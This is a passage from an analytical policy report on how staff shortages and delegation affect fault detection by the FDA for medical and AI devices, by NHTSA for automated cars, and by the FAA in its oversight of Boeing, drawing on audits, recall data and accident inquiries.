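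The center has lost experience. One reviewer told MedTech Dive that several divisions had no team leads because all of them had left for industry. In the inspections office, three of the eight directors and deputies for medical products remained. Sean Boyd, a former head of one of the device center's offices, said a new reviewer needs two to three years of training, so someone hired in spring 2026 may not be fully trained until 2028 or 2029. The health department said the FDA was hiring more than 1,000 reviewers, inspectors and investigators. On 25 March 2026 the government's jobs website listed 13 FDA openings, although one listing can cover several posts.

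### Deadlines met, but less feedback

The device center kept up its pace despite these losses. FDA's *CDRH Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists nine goals for review speed and describes all of them as on track. The center received 21,780 submissions and authorized 124 novel devices, up from 120 the year before. In *Tarver: CDRH on track to meet MDUFA metrics despite personnel losses* (Al-Faruque, 2025), the head of AdvaMed said in October 2025 that his group had not seen the center fall behind but lacked current information on all pending applications.

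Two explanations are plausible. The FDA may have brought back enough reviewers to do the work properly, or fewer reviewers may have met the same deadlines by working longer hours or spending less time on each file. Less time per file would mean more missed faults, as in the simple model.

Lawyers and consultants who help companies with FDA submissions gave MedTech Dive some evidence of less thorough reviews. One said that the agency's letters about problems in a submission had become less detailed, so companies didn't know how to respond. Another received requests to change a device's label as late as two days before clearance, much like the rushed labeling before drug review deadlines. A third described new reviewers who took over in the middle of a review and reversed their predecessors' positions, usually by being more cautious. In one case involving AI, the FDA commented on how a company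 should analyze its product's performance, and a year later changed the performance it expected.

These are a few accounts from people whose clients want quick and predictable decisions. These people can see delays and contradictions, but not faults that a reviewer overlooked. A cautious newcomer may catch a fault that the previous reviewer would have let through. The shorter letters are more worrying for detection, since a reviewer who has studied a problem closely can usually explain it in detail. But a reviewer may have understood the problem and lacked the time to write it up.

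The other public measures are no better at showing whether the FDA is missing more faults.

| Measure | Result for 2025 | What it can show about missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Review goals | All nine on track | Little, since rushed reviews also meet deadlines |
| Novel devices authorized | 124, against 120 in 2024 | Little, since the count includes good and bad decisions |
| Medical product inspections | About as many as before, with fewer abroad | Coverage, but not how thorough the visits were |
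| Warning letters about devices | 59, more than in 2024 | Some faults that staff found, but not those they missed |
| Public notices about device recalls | 110, more than in 2024 | Little, since the FDA also began announcing more recalls early |

Rhonda Mecl, a former deputy director of device inspections, told MedTech Dive that investigators may have kept up the number of inspections by working longer hours. If so, the effect of the cuts could appear later, when those investigators burn out or resign.

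### When more missed faults would show

The published recall studies cannot yet show any effect of the cuts, because their data end in 2024. Among the devices Ren and colleagues studied, the median time from authorization to recall was 458 days. A device the FDA authorized at the start of April 2025 would reach that point in early July 2026. Many devices authorized that spring had also spent months under review before the cuts.

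Even with newer data, AI devices alone may be too few to reveal a change. Suppose the FDA authorizes 250 AI devices a year. At the first-year rate Lee and colleagues found, companies would recall about 8 or 9 of them within a year. If reviewers missed 40 percent more faults, as in the simple model of a one-fifth staff cut, and recalls rose in proportion, the expected number would be about 12. But chance alone would produce 12 or more recalls in about 15 percent of years with no increase in missed faults.

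Researchers could get a clearer answer by studying all 510(k) devices together. The FDA clears about 3,000 a year. If companies normally recall 2 percent of them in the first year, a 40 percent increase would raise recalls from 60 to 84, which would very rarely happen by chance. Researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as riskier products or more cautious manufacturers, and a result for devices in general might not hold for AI devices.

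The FDA could get an answer sooner by asking experienced reviewers to reexamine a sample of AI files from before and after the cuts, without telling them which were which. This would take those reviewers away from new submissions, and it could not reveal faults that the files contain no evidence of.

### Private reviewers

An agency with too few reviewers can also have outside organizations review some submissions. A 1997 law lets device manufacturers send some 510(k) submissions to a private organization that the FDA has accredited. The organization reviews the submission and recommends a decision, and the FDA then decides. The law excludes the highest-risk devices, devices with no predicate, permanent implants and devices that sustain life.

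*The 510(k) Third Party Review Program* (Miller, Blanks and Yagi, 2023) supports the program but describes serious problems. The share of 510(k) submissions that went through the program fell from 9.3 percent in 2008 to 2.4 percent in 2020. FDA reviewers often found gaps in the private reviews, contacted the manufacturer themselves and repeated the work. The share of third-party submissions still waiting for a final FDA decision rose from zero in fiscal 2020 to 8 percent in 2021 and 30 percent in 2022. In August 2021 the FDA withdrew one organization's accreditation because it had misrepresented the identity, qualifications and signature of its final reviewer.

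When the FDA repeats a private review, it catches some of the faults that the private reviewer missed but saves little or no staff time. If it stopped repeating reviews, it would save time but would have to trust reviewers whom the manufacturer chooses and pays, just as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. Whether delegation would lower the miss rate depends on how often private device reviewers report the faults they find, and nobody has published that figure.

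Recall records give some reason for concern about private reviewers. An FDA analysis in the National Academies' *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011) found that recalled devices were more likely than others to have been privately reviewed. This is surprising because the private review program excludes some of the most dangerous devices. But private reviewers may have handled more devices of types that companies often recall, and the analysis predates most AI devices.

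Data on AI devices are inconclusive. Ren and colleagues compared devices eligible for private review with ineligible ones. Companies had recalled 5.5 percent of the eligible devices and 4.1 percent of the others. After adjustment, however, the ineligible devices appeared riskier, with 1.67 times the recall rate (range 0.86 to 5.05). The comparison is also weak evidence about the quality of private reviews, because most manufacturers with an eligible device still send it to the FDA.

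A cheaper way to save staff time is to pick out the files that need the most attention. *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices Receiving 510(k) Clearance* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) covers 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. Companies had recalled 11.4 percent of them by the end of 2020. The recall rate was about 9 percentage points higher for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls than for devices whose predicates had none. Fewer than 1 percent of devices fell into the higher-risk group, so reviewers could give all of them extra time with little extra work. These devices account for only a small share of recalls, though, and reviewers would need other warning signs to find the rest.

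Miller and colleagues suggest expanding private review by automatically sending simple devices to private organizations when the FDA has too many files, which would free its staff for AI and other complex products. The FDA would still review a minimum share of each type of device so that its reviewers do not lose their experience. This system would send out the most files when the FDA was busiest and had the least time to check the private reviews. Some of those files could be for AI products, since nearly half of the devices in Ren and colleagues' study were of types eligible for private review.

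### The petition to exempt radiology software

A more drastic way to save reviewers' time is to end premarket review for some AI products. In April 2026 the FDA rejected a petition to exempt certain radiology software from 510(k) review under some conditions (Al-Faruque, *This Week at FDA*, 2026). The petition covered software that marks suspicious areas on a scan, helps to diagnose them, or alerts doctors to urgent cases. The program that flags bleeding on head scans is in the last group. The FDA said that the exemption would not be in the public interest and that the agency had no legal power to grant it.

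The law allows the FDA to exempt a moderate-risk device if premarket review is not needed to assure that it is safe and effective, so the petitioners had to argue that radiology software met this test. The recall data offer them some support, since companies had recalled only 2.1 percent of AI devices that consist of software alone. A radiologist usually reads the scan as well and may catch the software's mistakes. Rogers found no detectable harm when the FDA stopped reviewing a set of older devices, which also supports an exemption. An exemption could also save FDA staff a lot of time, because radiology accounts for 692 of the 903 AI devices that Ren and colleagues studied. The staff could spend that time on newer products or on finding faults after release.

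The low recall rate is weaker support than it looks, because errors in this kind of software are hard to notice. When a program fails to flag a bleed, the scan may wait behind less urgent ones. The radiologist finds the bleed an hour later, and hospital staff may not realize that the software should have moved the scan to the front. Rogers's older devices are also a weak guide to AI products, because doctors and manufacturers already knew many of the ways those devices could fail.

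An exemption would also remove the only step where a government reviewer always looks at the evidence. The FDA would then depend mostly on manufacturers to find and report faults, and on recall and inspection staff who already skip some of their checks.

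## Automated driving: manufacturers certify, a small federal office investigates

Carmakers in the United States already sell cars without prior government review. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put its first Cybercabs, robotaxis with no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. Tesla had itself certified that the car met every applicable federal standard. The same day NHTSA, the car safety regulator, opened an inquiry into the technical data behind the certification, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Among other things, the agency wanted to know how far the certification relied on Tesla's own judgment that some standards did not apply.

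Those standards do not cover how well software drives, and the administration was still developing requirements for this in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). For now, NHTSA has to find driving faults after the cars are in use.

### How NHTSA learns of a fault

Most leads come from car owners. NHTSA receives about 80,000 complaints a year, according to its budget request for 2026 (NHTSA, 2025). Manufacturers also send quarterly "early warning" data, such as warranty claims and reports of deaths and injuries. The federal order on crash reports, in force since 2021, covers automated driving and also driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but need an attentive driver. NHTSA amended the order in 2025 to reduce the burden on companies.

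Staff also follow the news and social media, and anyone can petition for an investigation. In September 2026 a petitioner alleged that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in active school zones and sent links to three videos. NHTSA took 16 days to open a file on the petition, according to its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

Complaints reveal problems more reliably in cars with drivers than in robotaxis. A driver who feels the brakes weaken knows something is wrong, but a robotaxi passenger looking at a phone may not notice that the car has passed a stopped school bus. The company owns the car and keeps its records, and the federal order covers only crashes. NHTSA (2026) describes research on independent trip recorders, which could give the agency evidence that does not come from the manufacturer.

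### One screener, 330 complaints a day

NHTSA's worst documented failure to detect a defect involved an ignition switch in General Motors (GM) cars. The switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was being driven, which shut off the engine and disabled the air bags. NHTSA had been receiving reports of the fault since 2003, but GM did not begin recalling the cars until February 2014. GM's compensation fund later approved claims for more than 110 deaths.

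*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes how NHTSA screened complaints. One employee read all of them, about 330 a day in 2014, and spent half of each day on other work. In an eight-hour day, that left him about 44 seconds per complaint. He set aside about 90 percent and sent the rest to eight other screeners. Four of the eight did not consistently search for similar complaints, in some cases because it took too long.

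Some staff lacked training as well as time. In 2007 GM gave the agency a report in which a Wisconsin state trooper identified the ignition switch as a possible reason the air bags had not deployed in a fatal crash. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report, but neither recorded the possible link. Officials told the auditors that they had been unsure when the air bags were supposed to deploy. Three screeners assigned to air bags had no training in them.

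In November 2007 NHTSA considered a proposal to investigate the air bag failures and decided against it. A senior official asked for more information, but the screener monitoring the issue left in 2008, and the division chief never reassigned the task. This is unusually direct evidence that a departure contributed to a missed fault.

The data were also poor. GM filed similar reports of the fault under "engine", "electrical" and "steering", while NHTSA's contractors filed one driver's complaint about engine shutoffs under headlight switches. The agency had the power to inspect manufacturers' records but had never used it to check their early warning data. It could also request the documents behind the data. As its workload grew, these requests fell from an average of 23 a year in 2006–2009 to four a year in 2010–2014.

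GM admitted to prosecutors in 2015 that it had concealed the defect from NHTSA between 2012 and the recall. The recall might have come about two years sooner if GM had disclosed the defect in 2012, and almost seven years sooner if NHTSA's staff had understood the trooper's report.

The ignition switch was a mechanical part, but the same office investigates automated cars. Its staff now need to understand software as well as air bags, so a lack of training could do even more harm.

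### More staff, but slow investigations

After the GM recall, NHTSA expanded its defects office. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) reports that the office's main divisions grew from 54 full-time employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021. Annual complaints barely changed, from nearly 78,000 in 2014 to about 75,000 in 2019, but the share that NHTSA selected for closer review rose from about 10 percent to 43 percent. The two percentages may not measure exactly the same thing, but such a large difference suggests that staff were examining many more complaints.

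The new staff did not open more investigations. The office opened an average of 18 preliminary evaluations (the first stage of an investigation) a year in 2015–2017 and 17 a year in 2018–2021. The new staff may still have found problems, because manufacturers often start a recall after informal talks with the agency, before it opens an investigation. In 2019 NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls.

Informal talks can also fail. In one case, the office decided not to investigate because it expected the manufacturer to act. Four months later the manufacturer could not remember discussing the problem and had done nothing.

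Investigations were also slow. In the auditors' sample from 2018 and 2019, 26 of 27 missed their targets. Preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 617 days, against a target of 120, and engineering analyses for 1,001 days, against a target of 365. Eleven of the 27 were still open, so the final averages must have been higher. NHTSA has since lengthened its targets to eight months for preliminary evaluations and 18 months for engineering analyses.

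Staff blamed limited resources, but also slow approvals by managers, extensions for manufacturers and databases that could not share information. Hiring more investigators would not have prevented one delay, in which managers granted an extension in April 2021 but did not tell the investigator, and nobody drafted the paperwork until October.

### The cuts of 2025

NHTSA had 805 employees in fiscal 2024, up from 675 a year earlier (Fortune, 2025). It laid off 4 percent of its staff in February 2025 (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Laid Off 4% of Staff, Spokesperson Says*, 2025), and many more people then took buyouts or retired. Staffing fell from 772 employees to 555, according to congressional data reviewed by Reuters, as Burnett reported in Automotive World. The Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026) lists 554 employees for January 2026.

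After the February layoffs, a spokesman said that NHTSA was still considerably larger than four years earlier because the previous administration had expanded it by 30 percent. That growth rate implies that the agency had about 620 employees before the expansion, so by January 2026 it was smaller than it had been then.

NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* forecasts a further fall from 590 full-time equivalents in 2026 to 544 in 2027. The fall comes from moving 59 positions to a department-wide fund rather than eliminating them. The budget also adds 13 full-time equivalents to count a full year of work by people who joined during 2026, which suggests that NHTSA planned some hiring.

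The budget does not list how many people investigate defects or work on automation. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said the automation office had only four people at one point (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Warns Trump Administration Gutting of NHTSA Puts Americans at Risk*). This office works on rules, so its losses probably affect new standards more than the detection of defects. In June 2025 NHTSA said it was expanding the office and could still do all its safety-critical work (Carrier Management (2025)). The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said his department had not cut any safety-critical employees (Claims Journal (2025)), which could be true even if experienced investigators chose to leave.

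Cantwell said NHTSA launched 41 percent fewer recall investigations in 2025 than in 2024. The law firm Sidley's *Open for Business*, which is more positive about the agency's pace, counts one new investigation in the administration's first two months and 28 from mid-March through November. NHTSA had opened 98 in 2023 and 2024 together, so if the counts cover the same kinds of cases, the pace over the whole period was about 30 percent slower. The staff losses could explain the slowdown, but so could the initial pause under a new administration.

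### How long four faults lasted

Detection delay is the time from the first known event caused by a fault to the regulator's first action. Unlike a miss rate, it can be measured without knowing how many faults remain hidden. But it leaves out faults that nobody finds, and the first event may be recognizable only in hindsight. A prompt first action may also achieve nothing, so the table includes the remedy.

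| Fault | First known event | Who noticed | First NHTSA investigation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM ignition switch | 2003 | Drivers, later a state trooper | None before the recall | Recall from February 2014 |
| Inattentive drivers using Tesla's Autopilot | May 2016 | Tesla reported a fatal crash | June 2016, closed in January 2017; another in August 2021 | Recall in December 2023 |
| Cruise robotaxi dragging a pedestrian | 2 October 2023 | Cruise employees | 16 October 2023 | Recall on 7 November 2023 |
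| Waymo robotaxis passing stopped school buses | September 2025 | Someone filming in Atlanta; school districts | October 2025 | Software fix by 17 November 2025; NHTSA is now reviewing whether it was adequate |

In May 2016 a man died in Florida when his Tesla, with the driver-assistance system Autopilot on, hit a truck that was crossing the road. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month but closed it without finding a defect. In its closing report, the agency stated that crashes had fallen by almost 40 percent after Tesla introduced automatic steering. Randy Whitfield, a statistician, sued for the underlying data and showed in 2019 that most of the cars lacked the mileage records needed for this calculation.

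In 2016 a good statistician could have caught the error, though more investigators might not have helped. The 2015 audit had already found that NHTSA employees who interpreted statistical tests had no training in statistics. In August 2021 NHTSA opened a new investigation after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. The investigation led 28 months later to a recall of more than two million cars to add safeguards meant to keep drivers attentive. Insurance Journal reported that in February 2025 the agency was still investigating whether those safeguards were adequate.

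In the Cruise case, more candor from the company would have mattered most. A human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of its written crash reports to NHTSA, so extra screeners could not have found it there. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty over the reports. An honest report could have saved up to three weeks.

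Waymo issued its first fix only about two months after the Atlanta video. The fault had caused cars to pass school buses after slowing or stopping, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the fix, and the agency took another 354 days to open an inquiry into whether it had worked.

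More staff could plausibly have shortened this second delay. NHTSA already had an investigation open, and outsiders were recording violations. St-Pierre (2026) reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that schools in Austin had counted 19 and schools in Atlanta six. An investigator could have compared the dates of new violations with the date of the fix. But NHTSA may have been waiting for more evidence from Waymo. NHTSA could also have checked the fix within weeks if Waymo had been required to report every illegal pass, including those without a crash.

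### The case for self-certification

Manufacturers can fix automated cars much faster than most mechanical products. Waymo finished updating its software about a month after NHTSA opened its investigation, and filed the formal recall of 3,067 vehicles three weeks later (Wilson, 2026, in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). A mechanical recall can take years because owners have to bring in their cars. If Waymo had needed federal approval for the update and the review had taken 90 days, its cars would have run the old software until February.

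The company also has far more data than a government tester could collect. If a fault appears once in 10 million miles, a tester needs about 30 million miles of driving for a 95 percent chance of seeing it, which a large robotaxi fleet can supply but no government test track could. Premarket review might therefore miss many rare faults even with a large staff.

Still, a fast update helps only if someone has found the fault and the update fixes it. Company data help NHTSA only when companies share them fully and on time. In 2025 the agency investigated Tesla's delays in reporting crashes that involved automated driving and driver assistance, according to CBT News.

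Self-certification could therefore work with a small federal office if companies reported faults honestly and checked their own fixes well. When they don't, NHTSA needs people who can demand the right records and understand them. The agency told Congress in its 2026 budget request that collecting more data greatly increases its need for analysts and investigators, so more reporting would not replace these people.

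## Aircraft certification: what accident inquiries and audits found about delegation to Boeing

An airliner, unlike a car, needs federal approval before it can carry passengers, but the manufacturer's own employees do most of the checking for the FAA. Investigators and auditors examined who had checked what after two failures of the Boeing 737 MAX. Flight-control software contributed to crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people, and in January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new airplane. These inquiries studied one company and faults that every check had missed, so their findings can explain how faults go undetected but not how often.

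### Inside Boeing's ODA unit

The FAA approves aircraft in two steps. It first certifies the design, after engineers have shown that each system meets the safety rules. Each airplane then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate, before Boeing can deliver it.

Members of Boeing's ODA unit work on both steps. An engineer in the unit may read colleagues' analysis of a braking system and sign a finding that the system meets a particular rule. Other members inspect finished airplanes and issue the certificates, or decide whether a part that doesn't match the approved design is still safe to use. The FAA started the ODA program in 2009, partly to ease its workload, according to *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG).

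The FAA can keep any of these tasks for itself, so its engineers both make the findings that the agency has kept and supervise the unit. In a 2021 audit, DOT OIG found that the engineers who oversaw Boeing had trouble balancing the two jobs.

*Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reported from the same audit that that office had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers, while Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members. That is about 60 unit members for each engineer or technical project manager. If each of those 25 people worked 1,600 hours a year and did nothing but supervise, each unit member's work would get about 27 hours of attention a year.

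### How MCAS changed during certification

The 737 MAX is an update of a 1960s airliner, with larger engines mounted farther forward. At steep angles, the new engines tended to push the nose up more than the old ones did. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. In both crashes, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

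Boeing first designed MCAS for extreme maneuvers that a passenger flight would almost never make. It later expanded the software to work at lower speeds, in conditions that occur on normal flights. The expanded version could activate soon after takeoff, when pilots have little altitude to recover.

The FAA relied on Boeing to identify which changes from earlier 737s were significant. Boeing did not identify MCAS as one of them, so the agency's reviewers did not focus on it. The safety assessment Boeing submitted also left out key assumptions about how pilots would react to the system. Some people at the FAA knew that Boeing had expanded MCAS, but most of those who needed to understand the expansion did not.

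| Group at the FAA | What it knew about the expanded MCAS before the first crash |
|---|---|
| Test pilots | They knew of the change when they flew the MAX in summer 2016 |
| Staff who attended Boeing's briefings | Boeing mentioned the change but played down its importance |
| Certification engineers | They did not fully understand MCAS |
| The group that sets pilot training | Two Boeing pilots misled it about the change, as Boeing later admitted |

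Boeing admitted this in a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors. The training group had left MCAS out of its report on the MAX, so the airlines' manuals and training did not cover it either. Prosecutors charged one of the two pilots with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

The first MAX crashed in October 2018. FAA staff began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS in early January 2019, nearly 20 months after the airplane entered service. The staff concluded that the safety assessment was too unclear and incomplete for an independent reviewer to fully understand how MCAS worked. According to Gates, FAA managers were still reviewing that conclusion when a second MAX crashed in March.

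### Too few engineers or too little information

The training group's mistake is the clearest case of withheld information. A group twice as large that relied on the same two Boeing pilots would probably still have left MCAS out. But the FAA's own test pilots already knew about the change and could have told the training group without new staff or help from Boeing.

When FAA staff looked closely at the safety assessment in 2019, they found its gaps within about two months, so an engineer with enough time in 2016 might have found them too. But the 2019 staff knew which system to suspect. In 2016, MCAS was one of many changes to the airplane, and Boeing had not marked it as important.

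The small staff probably mattered most because it made the FAA rely on Boeing to choose what the agency reviewed. Twenty-five people can't examine every change to an airliner. But a larger office would not necessarily have done better under the same rules, because it might have spent its extra hours on the changes Boeing identified as significant. DOT OIG found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, which means the process was inadequate. The OIG made 14 recommendations and lists two as still open, including one to update the rule on how the FAA certifies changes to existing aircraft.

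The auditors also doubted that unit members were independent enough. Boeing managers had pressed some of them to approve findings without enough time for a review. Some Boeing engineers who assessed designs for the FAA also worked on the details of those designs, and the auditors recommended that the agency look into this possible conflict of interest.

On this evidence, the shortage of engineers did less direct harm than Boeing's withholding of information and FAA staff's failure to share what they knew. But the shortage made that harm more likely, because a small staff had to trust Boeing's account of its own product. It is not known whether 50 engineers would have caught the fault.

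Boeing understated the importance of its MCAS software, and companies with FDA-cleared AI devices could do the same with updates, because they make the first judgment about whether an update is significant. A regulator could examine a random sample of the updates that companies call minor. If 5 percent of them were actually significant, a sample of 60 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. To recognize it, the regulator would still need staff who can read the code or test the product.

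### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX was climbing through about 14,800 feet when a panel called a door plug blew out. A door plug fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra emergency exit. Eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), traces the fault to Boeing's factory in Renton, near Seattle.

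On 1 September 2023, workers there found five faulty rivets beside the plug. On 18 September, someone removed the four bolts that hold the plug down and opened it to give mechanics access to the rivets. Boeing's procedures required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for closing the plug and required an inspection afterwards, but nobody created one. The next evening, someone closed the plug without the bolts. Investigators never learned who had opened or closed it.

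Only members of Boeing's door team were allowed to close a door plug, and none were on duty that evening. The team's most experienced member, who had worked on 737 doors for about 25 years, was on leave. Four others whom investigators interviewed had less than two years' experience with these doors and had never opened a plug. A Boeing executive estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about half to 25 or 30 percent over the decade before the inquiry. When a regulator relies on a manufacturer's own checks, staff turnover at either organization can therefore weaken oversight.

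Boeing's quality inspector also missed the fault. On 20 September she signed off the work after confirming that every rivet-related step had a signature. She did not look at the airplane, and because there was no removal record, the paperwork did not show that anyone had opened the plug.

The FAA almost certainly made the last check before delivery of the 737 MAX that had the blowout in 2024. The agency says it took over issuing 737 MAX certificates in 2019, and DOT OIG dates the change to 26 November of that year, although some news reports place it after the blowout. FAA staff had carried out more than 900 final inspections by August 2023. According to the NTSB, Alaska Airlines received the airplane on 31 October 2023, so under this rule an FAA employee must have issued its certificate.

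A final inspection was unlikely to find the missing bolts, whoever carried it out, because wall panels already covered them. The plug was still open at 5:09 p.m. on 19 September. A photograph sent at about 6:39 p.m. shows it closed, with three of the four bolts missing and the fourth position hidden from view. Boeing's records show that workers finished installing the wall panels the same day, so the missing bolts were visible for a few hours at most. The blowout shows that a final inspection misses faults that finished walls conceal, but not whether FAA or Boeing employees are better inspectors.

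An inspector on the factory floor could have seen the missing bolts, but only by being in the right place that evening. The FAA had assigned five inspectors to 737 production, and the factory was building 30 to 38 airplanes a month. Someone closed the plug during the second shift, and DOT OIG found that the inspectors rarely worked outside the first shift on weekdays. Even with ten or twenty more inspectors, the FAA would probably not have had one at that airplane at the time.

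FAA inspectors might have noticed that workers kept removing parts without the right records. Boeing's instructions for removing parts were more than 50 pages long, and the company had substantially revised them 11 times in ten years. Between 2018 and 2023, the instructions came up in 16 compliance cases. The FAA opened seven of these and Boeing disclosed the other nine. The FAA accepted Boeing's remedy each time. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors carried out 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 possible violations, but none referred to the removal instructions.

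The NTSB found that the FAA's ineffective audit planning and enforcement contributed to the door plug blowout. The FAA's systems did not connect the earlier cases to the next year's audits, and the agency normally destroyed enforcement records after five years. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA", according to NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025).

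The head of the FAA told Congress in June 2024 that its oversight had been "too hands-off", Fortune (2024) reported. The agency put more inspectors in the factory and began hiring over 15 more for Boeing and its suppliers. It also ordered an audit of the 737 MAX production lines and supply chain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Aviation Administration Oversight of Boeing*. The New York Times reported that the FAA carried out 89 product audits of Boeing in six weeks, of which Boeing failed 33, and that inspectors recorded 97 possible violations. Renton had received 53 product audits in the year before the blowout. Although audits were now much more frequent, inspectors still found about one possible violation per audit, as they had before. This suggests that many violations had gone undetected for lack of inspection, although the two sets of audits may have differed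 in scope and strictness.

### More than 300 audits

In fiscal years 2021 to 2023, the FAA completed more than 300 audits at Boeing and its suppliers, though its policy required only 54. DOT OIG concluded that production problems persisted partly because the agency did not target these audits well.

Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. Inspectors chose which to audit based on their own experience and what was happening on the floor that day. A senior FAA official said new inspectors often have narrow experience and choose the areas they already know. The audit system did not record processes that passed, so nobody could list the ones inspectors had never examined. Boeing had data on which areas, workers and shifts produced the most rework at its 787 plant, but the inspectors who rated the risk of each area there did not ask for that data.

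Inspectors also tended to treat repeated faults as separate events. They recorded 107 violations in inspection and testing at the 737 factory over the three years and classified only three as systemic. One of the violations they called isolated was in work instructions that Boeing used on every airplane. Boeing did not have to find the root cause of an isolated violation. Even when it did report a cause, the FAA sometimes accepted a poor explanation, on at least three occasions one that began "program mindset institutionalized inertia".

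The FAA could have caught some faults with very little extra staff time by asking for the results of first article inspections. In these inspections, a factory that has started making a part must check an early example against the full design. Only one of the 787's seven fuselage sections had passed, and it was also the only one with no reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did two of these inspections, and 56 percent of the measured features failed in one and 99 percent in the other. The FAA manager who oversaw 787 production did not know that Boeing had used sections without a completed inspection, and FAA rules did not require inspectors to ask for the results. Faulty parts from suppliers later led to losses of more than $5.8 billion.

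More inspectors would help with some of the weaknesses that the auditors found, but others need better records or rules.

| Weakness | Would more inspectors help? |
|---|---|
| Few audits outside weekday first shifts | Yes, if the FAA assigned them to other shifts |
| Inspectors choose areas they know | Yes, if the new staff had different experience |
| No record of processes that passed | No, the audit system has to change |
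| No requirement to review first article inspections | Only if the FAA told them to ask |
| No easy way to identify repeat violations | A little, if they stayed long enough to remember earlier cases |

The FAA's enforcement system could not easily find similar past cases, so inspectors relied on memory to recognize repeat violations. This made turnover especially harmful, because when an experienced inspector left, the agency could lose its only means of linking a new violation to an old one. A searchable record would make the FAA less dependent on retaining particular inspectors.

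The FAA opened about 37 percent of the nearly 1,100 noncompliance cases at Boeing in those three years, and Boeing disclosed the rest. The FAA's share is much larger than the FDA's 4 percent of device recalls, but many of these violations were far less serious than a recall. Boeing also had a reason to report violations itself, because the FAA waives penalties for those that a company discloses promptly and corrects.

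Vacancies are a more direct problem at the FAA office that oversees United Airlines, where a 2026 audit by the inspector general found that 33 percent of posts were vacant and that staff had done some inspections remotely. In the simple model of reviewers' hours, leaving a third of posts empty would raise the miss rate from 20 to 34 percent if the remaining staff kept checking everything. The auditors did not measure how many faults the office missed.

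Remote inspection keeps up the number of checks but may make each one less effective. An inspector on a video call sees only what the person holding the camera shows. That may be enough to check a document, but an inspector walking through a hangar can notice something that nobody intended to show. Working remotely limits AI evaluators less, because they can run many of the same tests on a model from anywhere, but they still depend on the developer for access to internal records and to the people who built the model.

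### Pressure on unit members

A delegated check can also fail because the employee who finds a fault does not report it. In 2016, while certifying the MAX, Boeing surveyed its unit members. Among those who answered, 39 percent had perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure, according to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee. These figures do not show how many findings the pressure changed.

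After the crashes, Congress had the FAA set up an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture and its ODA unit. The panel drew on seven surveys and more than 250 interviews and reported in February 2024. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety. Boeing's reorganization of the unit left managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but they could still retaliate against unit members through their salaries or their place in the furlough order. As with Gujarat's pollution auditors, the company's control over pay is a serious weakness, even if managers rarely abuse it.

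Evidence from the factory floor is more mixed. Several production workers told the NTSB about pressure to meet deadlines, but most of them did not consider it undue. A few feared reprisals for reporting problems. The investigators had too few interviews to judge whether harmful pressure existed on the production line.

The FAA was slow to examine complaints of pressure. DOT OIG reviewed 34 allegations that Boeing had forwarded to the FAA. The FAA had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days. Waits of more than a year give unit members less reason to complain. Boeing often left out details that the FAA needed, and in 2023 the FAA added a layer of review that lengthened its time limit from 30 to 75 days. The auditors blamed these two problems for the delays, rather than a shortage of staff.

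When Boeing's unit issued the certificates, the company could present an airplane for inspection at any time, even if that left the inspector too little time before delivery. After the FAA took over issuing them, it required Boeing to schedule inspections in advance, which took hardly any extra work. The agency could keep that rule when unit members do the inspecting.

### Alternating weeks

In August 2023, five months before the blowout, FAA officials asked to return the task of issuing certificates to Boeing. The official who drafted the request said airplane quality had steadily improved. DOT OIG analyzed that official's data and found the opposite trend. FAA inspectors had recorded an average of nearly three more issues per 737 in July 2023 than in December 2020. The officials had no criteria for returning the task and did not know about the open allegations of pressure.

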